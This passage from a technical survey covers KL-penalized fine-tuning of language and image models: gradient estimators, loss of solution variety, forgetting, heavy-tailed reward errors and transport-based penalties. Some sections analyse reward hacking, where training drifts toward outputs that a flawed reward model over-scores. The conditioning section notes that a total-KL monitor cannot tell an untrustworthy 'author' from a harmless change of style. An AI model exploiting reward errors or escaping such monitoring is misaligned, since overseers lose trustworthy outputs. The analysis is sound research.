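Putting k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. A plausible explanation for the collapse with k3 in the reward is that k3 is never negative, so it penalizes a text that has become rarer than under the base model, whereas the correct penalty would reward it. Once such a text's penalty exceeds the average, training makes the text even rarer.

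GRPO as usually implemented puts k3 in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that for a single choice among fixed options, this replaces the tilt with

q(x) = p(x) / (λ(c − r(x))),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the four outputs with scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7 from earlier, the two optima are:

| Output | Base | Tilt, λ = 1 | k3 in the loss, λ = 1 | Tilt, λ = 3 | k3 in the loss, λ = 3 |
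|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.179 | 0.008 | 0.065 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.326 | 0.242 | 0.119 | 0.096 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.079 | 0.064 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.296 | 0.418 | 0.794 | 0.775 |

Outputs with equal reward keep their base proportions, so B remains 1.5 times as likely as C. But at λ = 3 the worst output is eight times as common as it is under the tilt.

Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in a problem with 100 options and random rewards by measuring the KL divergence from the tuned model to the tilt. With the correct gradient, the divergence fell and then levelled off, at a lower value when each update used more samples. With k3 in the loss, it levelled off at a higher value, and the model approached the distribution in the formula above rather than the tilt.

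Each token in a text affects which tokens come later, and hence the later penalties, but a penalty in the loss treats each token separately and ignores this effect. Flow-GRPO ignores the same effect between denoising steps. Tang and Munos found that this omission matters when the two models are far apart. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 70 billion by minimizing the KL divergence alone. Token-level k3 made little progress, the correct token-level gradient did better, and gradients that counted later tokens did better still. In ordinary reward training on MATH, a set of competition problems, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They suggest that the tuned model was still close enough to the base for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal.

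Shah and colleagues did find a difference on MATH, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the two stable combinations. For Qwen at λ = 20, accuracy with k1 in the reward was higher than with k3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama the advantages were 16% and 4%. These gains support the correct gradient as a practical choice, but accuracy doesn't show whether either model was near its tilt. Stronger penalties also lowered Qwen's scores, including on the science questions, so staying closer to the base model did not improve performance outside the training task.

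Other work reduces the noise or the bias. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) averages over all possible next tokens at each point in a sampled text instead of using only the token drawn. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, which is half the squared log ratio. On fresh samples, k2 in the loss has the correct gradient for each token even though its value is a biased estimate. The k3 value improves the logged estimate but doesn't affect training, because the optimizer uses only the gradient.

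Large training runs often update the model on texts that an older version wrote, and then none of the four combinations is unbiased. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on a number puzzle, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty. A KL term can therefore stabilize training even when it doesn't train the model toward the tilted distribution.

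### Lost proofs

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of variety in a large model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The reward was 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. They then sampled 256 attempts at each of 200 new problems and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

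A model tuned using GRPO without a KL penalty did much better than the base model on the first attempt, but the base model overtook it by 16 attempts. Many problems of medium difficulty became easy, but the tuned model failed to solve others in 256 attempts, even though the base model could sometimes solve them. On one problem, the tuned model wrote the same proof 16 times. Exact conditioning on validity can't cause such losses, because it raises the probability of every valid proof by the same factor.

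With a penalty weight of 0.1, or λ = 10, only three problems became unsolvable. This is good evidence that the penalty preserves variety, but the model had not reached the tilted distribution. At λ = 10, the tilt multiplies the odds of a valid proof by about 22,000, so the tilted model would solve a problem 99% of the time if the base model solves it once in 256 attempts. Its first-attempt accuracy would nearly equal the base model's accuracy over 256 attempts. The penalized model had lower first-attempt accuracy than unpenalized GRPO, which also fell short of that level. Part of the shortfall may be a failure to generalize, since the test problems were not in the training set.

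Kruszewski and colleagues also trained directly toward the base model conditioned on validity, using a family of divergences that runs from KL(p*‖q) at α = 0 to KL(q‖p*) at α = 1. With α = 0.999, the model behaved much like GRPO. With α = 0.25, it had the best pass@256 of all the methods and beat the base model at every k, though its first-attempt accuracy was lower than GRPO's. The target was the same throughout, so the loss of proofs came from how training approached it. The experiment doesn't show whether the network can't represent the target or the optimizer fails to reach it. They suggest raising α gradually during training to test this.

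### Forgetting other tasks

As with image models, training a language model on one task can change its behaviour on others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much performance on other tasks is harmed by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate supplied answers. They tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

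Across dozens of training settings per method, GRPO improved accuracy on the new task while scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern on its older drawer-opening tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. To test this thoroughly, they trained a small image classifier to label each even handwritten digit with any even digit, and each odd one with any odd digit, while keeping its ability to classify clothes. A quadratic curve in KL(p‖q) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and one in KL(q‖p) explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

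The stronger evidence comes from an intervention on the digit task, where the fully correct labelling with the smallest KL divergence from the base model could be calculated. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the training method mattered less than the distribution it led to. A comparison on the chemistry task showed that learning from the model's own answers, rather than the use of wrong answers, kept the divergence low. Reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers did about as well as GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

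Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, an idealized policy gradient ends at the fully successful distribution closest in KL to its starting point. If the model is unrestricted, that distribution is the base model conditioned on success, so no explicit penalty would be needed. But the proof assumes a procedure that alternates between reweighting the current outputs exactly and refitting the model to them. Ordinary gradient steps don't do this, and in the three-answer example above they turn a ratio of 2 into a ratio of 14.

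This also reconciles the result with the lost proofs. Both studies used GRPO without a penalty, but a model can keep its abilities on other tasks and still lose alternative solutions on the task it trains on. Forgetting, in Shenfeld and colleagues' sense, happens when training on some prompts harms performance on others. Kruszewski and colleagues saw the proportions of solutions to a single prompt change, whereas the tilt would have preserved them. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger KL on one task harms others, or whether the relationship holds for frontier models.

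### The tuned model as a conditioned predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) bases a safety strategy on the idea that fine-tuning can condition a pretrained model. It treats the pretrained model as a predictor of the data that people collect from the world. A prompt conditions the model, which then predicts the text that would probably follow. The paper describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way to condition the model. A developer could then get useful work from a powerful model by choosing conditions under which it predicts the work of a careful human researcher, and avoiding those under which it predicts the output of a dangerous AI.

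The strategy has limits even if the conditioning is exact. The developer can condition only on observations that could appear in the data, such as a camera image of a diamond in a vault, and not on the diamond actually being there. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure whether models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback are best described as predictors.

The later experiments justify more of that doubt when training has no KL penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues, following other teams, set the penalty to zero by default. Without a penalty, the result depends on the starting point and on when training stops. Stopping early is not equivalent to conditioning. In the three-answer example, stopping at 90% accuracy leaves the correct answers in a ratio of 5 to 1, and neither that ratio nor any later one matches what conditioning on "the answer is correct" would give. Some reward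 would still make the stopped model an exact tilt, but the developer didn't choose that reward and can't use it to predict what the model will do.

A correctly estimated penalty gives training the right target, the tilted distribution. The proof experiment suggests that the penalty also prevents most of the loss of variety, although training may end well before the model reaches that target.

Shenfeld and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that a model close to its base in KL keeps most of its other abilities. A small KL doesn't establish which author the model is predicting. If 5% of the base model's continuations of a prompt come from an untrustworthy kind of author, conditioning on that kind of author gives a KL divergence of only log 20, or about 3.0, however long the text is. A developer who monitors only the total KL couldn't distinguish this from a harmless change of style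 with the same KL.

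## When the exact tilt is the wrong target

A model can match its tilted distribution exactly and still be worse than its base model. The proofs in the earlier sections show that the tilt is the best compromise between a given reward and a KL penalty, but the reward may not be worth optimizing, and KL divergence may penalize the wrong kind of change.

### The case for the tilt

The exact tilt has the smallest KL divergence from the base of any distribution with the same expected reward. If a developer tilts a base model p by r_1 and then tilts the result by r_2, the final distribution is proportional to p(x)exp(λ_1r_1(x) + λ_2r_2(x)), whichever tilt comes first. Tilting by -r_1 with the same strength λ_1 undoes the first tilt. The target is also easy to interpret, because the developer can calculate how much the training favoured one output over another from the probabilities under the base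 and tilted models.

Almost any target distribution is an exact tilt of the base model under some reward, so we can always attribute a bad result to the reward or its scale. In practice, though, a better reward may be impossible to write down.

### A correct update on wrong evidence

Suppose half of a base model's pictures have a true quality of 0 and half have a true quality of 1. The reward model scores them correctly, except for one picture in a million, a glitch with a true quality of 0 that it scores as 10.

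| λ | Poor | Good | Glitch | Measured reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 0.01% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 27% | 72% | 1.2% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 8% | 37% | 54% | 5.81 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 99.1% | 9.92 | 0.01 |

The tilt works as intended up to λ = 1, but by λ = 1.5 the glitch makes up more than half of all samples. An output with base probability π and an excess score of e starts to dominate the samples when λ reaches roughly log(1/π)/e, so a test at a slightly lower λ shows little sign of the problem. In Bayesian terms, the update is correct but the evidence from the reward model is false. At λ = 2, that evidence favours the glitch over a good picture by exp(18) to 1.

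Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how common such errors must be to defeat a KL penalty. They write the measured reward as V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. The answer depends on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability that X exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If it is, some models have an arbitrarily high measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, but no better true quality than the base.

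The proof works by very slightly raising the probability of an enormous error. Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of an error above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds 15 to the average measured reward, but the KL divergence from the base distribution is only 0.0003. The other 99.999% of samples follow the base distribution almost exactly. If the errors were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

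With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every positive λ, so the tilt doesn't exist and the regularized objective has no maximum. Accordingly, Kwa and colleagues say that their low-KL models are only one family of models that achieve a very high objective, and that the result of training depends on the training dynamics. A real reward model takes texts of limited length as input, so its scores have a maximum and the tilt exists. If the scores are close to heavy-tailed below that maximum, the tilt behaves like the one in the table.

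Milder errors may do no harm. If the error X is independent of the true quality V under the base model and Z is finite, the weight splits into exp(λV)exp(λX), and V has the same distribution as under a perfect reward with the same λ. The error only adds KL divergence that doesn't improve quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed, independent errors and no upper limit on V, the true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

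Independence is a strong condition, and it fails in the table, where every over-scored picture is a bad one. The weaker condition that the error averages zero at every level of quality isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues consider a true quality drawn from N(0,1) and an error drawn from N(0,4) when the quality is between −1 and 1, with no error otherwise. Under the tilt, the average quality is 0.46 at λ = 1 and 0.49 at λ = 2, whereas a perfect reward would have given 1 and 2. Exponential weighting raises the weight of over-scored outputs more than it lowers the weight of under-scored ones, so probability moves to the outputs that the reward model scores least reliably, which in this example all have a quality between −1 and 1.

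Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for language. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normal, but its scores for random token sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards, and the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The chat model would almost never write that input, so producing it 1% of the time would require a KL of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about these reward models in 2024, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Milder damage is also possible with light tails. Earlier experiments found that heavily optimizing a learned reward lowers true quality, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality.

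The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. If the developer in the example caps scores at 1, the tilt at λ = 2 produces 88% good pictures and about two glitches per million. A cap on a learned preference score loses little, since scores far above those of any good picture are probably errors. Capping the reward would be a mistake for an agent that trades shares, an example from Kwa and colleagues, because the reward should reflect rare huge gains and losses.

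### Small differences in score, large differences in probability

Even an accurate reward can leave the tilt with little variety, because a large λ turns small differences in reward into enormous probability ratios. At λ = 1,000, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, an advantage of a tenth of a point counts as practically conclusive evidence under the Bayesian reading. Nobody is that confident in a preference score, so a collapse in variety at this λ suggests that the designer has overstated the evidence.

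With a lower λ, the base model's probabilities matter again. One of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples has two good outputs with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and base probabilities of about 1.7% and 0.26%. They are equally likely under the tilt at λ = 7.6. Below that value the lower-reward output is more likely, and at λ = 26 the higher-reward output is a hundred times as likely as the other. A designer who wants both outputs can choose a λ that suits this pair, but a third output would generally need a different λ.

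GX-Chen and colleagues go further and argue that correct optimization should produce the loss of diversity seen after training, but their own experiment doesn't fully support this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run ended with a single answer. In most of those runs it was 1, the more likely answer under the base model. But because the two answers earn equal rewards, the exact tilt keeps them in their base ratio at any penalty strength, so a run that ends on the less likely answer hasn't reached that tilt.

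*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) offers an explanation that fits such runs better. It models training with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty, and gives each possible answer its own adjustable logit. If one correct answer starts out even slightly more likely than the others, it eventually takes all the probability, even though the rewards are equal. The three-answer calculation in the previous section shows how this begins. In real training, sampling noise could put any of the correct answers ahead early on, and a weak penalty might not restore the balance. Kruszewski and colleagues instead blame the direction of the KL divergence that training minimizes. Under both explanations, training would produce a less varied model than the tilt for equal rewards.

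The objection to the target is sound for graded rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues respond with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which applies the reward correction described earlier to every output scoring at or above a chosen threshold, making those outputs equally likely under the tilt. For the four pictures with aesthetic scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7, a threshold of 6 and λ = 3 give probabilities of 2%, 33%, 33% and 33%, whereas the ordinary tilt puts 79% on the last picture.

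In the integer task, MARA kept producing both answers, in many runs almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model on creative questions. MARA raised the score on a held-out reward model to between 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, and produced more functionally distinct answers. But it scored below the base model on a measure of variety in meaning, as did the other methods.

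*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected reward itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward r(x) by the model's current probability q(x) of producing it. If the gradient step treats the divided reward as fixed, the average update increases Σr(x)log q(x), which is largest when q(x) is proportional to r(x). Without a KL term, the four pictures would get probabilities of 21%, 25%, 25% and 29%, regardless of their probabilities under the base model.

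Both remedies weaken the base model's protection against flawed rewards. Suppose ten common answers and a million strange ones all pass a checker, and the strange ones together make up 1% of the base model's output. A distribution that gives every passing answer equal probability would produce strange ones almost every time. Some may be brilliant and others may exploit a bug in the checker, and only the base probabilities distinguished them. MARA delays this effect because it adjusts only the outputs that appear in a training batch.

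### Reweighting samples or moving them

A tilt can make good pictures more common, but it can't fix a crooked line of text in a particular picture. *SAGE* (2026) raises a similar objection for reasoning models, where the optimum still gives too little probability to solutions that the base model rarely finds.

For diffusion models, this is mostly a problem of large KL penalties, since a model that starts from Gaussian noise usually gives some density to almost every output. To make an output with base probability 10⁻²⁰ common, the tuned model needs a KL divergence of about 46 from the base model, even if that output is only slightly better than one the base model produces all the time. KL divergence depends on how probable outputs are, not on how similar they are.

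Transport penalties charge for distance instead. Moitra and colleagues replace the KL term with the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between p and q. They prove that the optimum moves each base sample y separately, to

T(y) = argmax_x {λr(x) − ‖x−y‖²}.

The proof treats the problem as choosing where to send each sample y. These choices don't constrain each other, so each sample can go to its own best destination.

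Their one-dimensional example has two equally likely clusters, centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7. The reward is −0.15(x−2)². They use λ = 1 for the tilt and λ = 1/0.15 for transport, so transport moves every sample halfway to 2.

| Distribution | Left cluster | Right cluster | Expected reward | Samples within 0.7 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50%, around −2 | 50%, around 2 | −1.27 | 3% |
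| Tilt | 11%, around −1.5 | 89%, around 2 | −0.26 | 3% |
| Transport | 50%, around 0 | 50%, around 2 | −0.32 | 48% |

The expected rewards are similar, but the tilt gets most of its improvement by dropping the left cluster. Transport keeps the two clusters equally common and improves the left one, but it does this by placing nearly half of the samples in a gap where the base model rarely produces samples. If the clusters were photographs and drawings, the gap might contain a pleasing mixture of the two or an incoherent one, and we can't tell which from the distance alone.

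Changing the penalty also changes which problems a fast algorithm can solve. For a concave reward on a convex domain, finding T(y) is a convex optimization problem, so Moitra and colleagues can sample the optimum efficiently. These rewards include the negative quadratics that make the KL tilt intractable. In the partition puzzle from the section on hardness, transport can move a corner of the cube to a nearby point where the weighted sum is zero. That point usually isn't a corner, so it doesn't describe a valid split, and transport has solved an easier problem than the puzzle. Convex quadratic rewards can be hard under a limit on the Wasserstein distance, although low-rank ones are tractable under the KL penalty.

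### Wasserstein-tilted flow maps

Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, turn the transport idea into a fine-tuning method for image generators. They don't measure the distance between finished pictures. Their cost for sending the starting noise x_0 to a picture y is the least change in velocity that gets it there:

c(x_0,y) = min ∫_0^1 ½‖dx_t/dt − v(x_t,t)‖² dt,

where v is the base velocity and the minimum is over all paths from x_0 to y. The cost is zero if y is the picture that the base model would have made. At the optimum, each start goes to the picture that maximizes λr(y) − c(x_0,y).

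This is the deterministic training problem from the section on starting noise, where Guo and colleagues used a squared velocity penalty as a practical substitute for the path KL. In the running example, with base N(0,1), reward −(x−2)² and λ = 1, the penalty for moving x_0 to y is (y−x_0)²/π. The optimum sends x_0 to (x_0 + 2π)/(1+π), so the finished samples follow N(1.52, 0.058). The tilt, N(4/3, 1/3), has a lower expected reward and almost six times the variance.

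The new objective is also a limit of the stochastic control problem behind adjoint matching. With constant noise of variance ε, the path KL equals the squared change in drift divided by 2ε, so it becomes infinite as the noise vanishes. Multiplying the KL by ε keeps it finite, and Mammadov and colleagues show that the rescaled KL converges to the transport cost. At the other extreme, memoryless noise gives the tilt. Dependence on the starting noise, which is a bias when the goal is the tilt, is part of the goal here.

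The practical advantage comes from flow maps, networks that jump from one time to any later time along a deterministic trajectory in a single evaluation. Training needs the gradient of the value, which is the reward of the finished picture minus the remaining control cost. From a noisy state, the method jumps to one random later time, measures the control cost there, and then jumps to the finished picture to measure the reward. This gives an unbiased estimate because a deterministic trajectory has only one outcome and the value involves no logarithm of an average. One loss trains the network's velocity to match the base velocity plus the estimated gradient, and a second keeps its long jumps consistent with its velocity. A simpler version that optimized the objective directly failed because training raised the reward by changing the long jumps and left the velocity almost unchanged.

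Mammadov and colleagues tuned a text-to-image flow map with the preference model HPSv2 as the reward. Diversity here is the average squared DreamSim distance between images generated from the same prompt.

| Model | Sampling steps | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0.255 | 0.665 | 0.426 |
| Base | 50 | 0.274 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
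| Adjoint matching | 50 | 0.357 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
| Wasserstein-tilted flow map | 4 | 0.401 | 1.383 | 0.250 |
| Wasserstein-tilted flow map | 50 | 0.398 | 1.416 | 0.217 |

At 50 steps, the new method had higher rewards than adjoint matching and slightly more diversity. Flow-GRPO kept more diversity but gained much less reward. The tuned model also works well in four steps, though at that setting it lost 41% of the base model's diversity. The method reached Flow-GRPO's best HPSv2 score with 280 times less compute, and adjoint matching's with 47 times less. These figures exclude the compute needed to convert an ordinary flow model into a flow map, which developers must do first if they don't already have one.

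On ImageNet, the new method's advantage was largest on the reward used in training. With one sampling step, it scored 0.319 on HPSv2, compared with 0.307 for VFM, which trains a noise distribution together with a one-step generator. VFM scored higher on ImageReward, 0.860 to 0.612, and the two methods had the same DreamSim diversity.

The image results support the training recipe more than the transport objective. In these experiments, Mammadov and colleagues used the reward gradient at the finished image without backpropagating it through the flow map. This gave higher rewards and more diversity than the exact gradient, but the optimality proof doesn't cover it. The comparisons also don't measure drift from the base model.

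They compared the two ideal targets in one dimension, with a base of N(0,1) and a smooth bump as the reward. With the bump five standard deviations from the base mean and λ = 7, transport reached an expected reward of 0.553 and the tilt reached 0.297. But KL divergence and transport cost have different units, so the same λ doesn't mean the same strength of regularization. A tilt with λ of about 11 would also reach 0.553.

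### What transport gives up

Transport does not keep the base model's proportions among outputs with equal reward. In the running example, the points 1.5 and 2.5 have the same reward. The density at 1.5 is 7.4 times the density at 2.5 under both the base model and the tilt, but about 4,000 times under the transport optimum. Mammadov and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because transport can reach distributions that no tilt by the same reward can produce. But because the proportions change, the result is not the base model conditioned on the evidence that the reward represents.

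Transport steps don't combine as simply as tilts either, so a team that adds rewards one after another would get a model that depends on the order. Suppose the rewards are −(x−2)² and −(x+2)², with λ = 1 and squared distance as the transport cost. A sample at 0 ends at −0.5 if the team applies the first reward and then the second, at 0.5 in the opposite order, and at 0 if it applies both at once.

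The two penalties also protect against different errors in the reward. A transport penalty discourages glitches that look nothing like the base model's pictures, even when a KL penalty would let them dominate the output. But it barely penalizes adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an ordinary picture can raise its score a great deal, because the altered picture is so close to the original. A KL penalty can discourage these examples if the base model almost never produces them.
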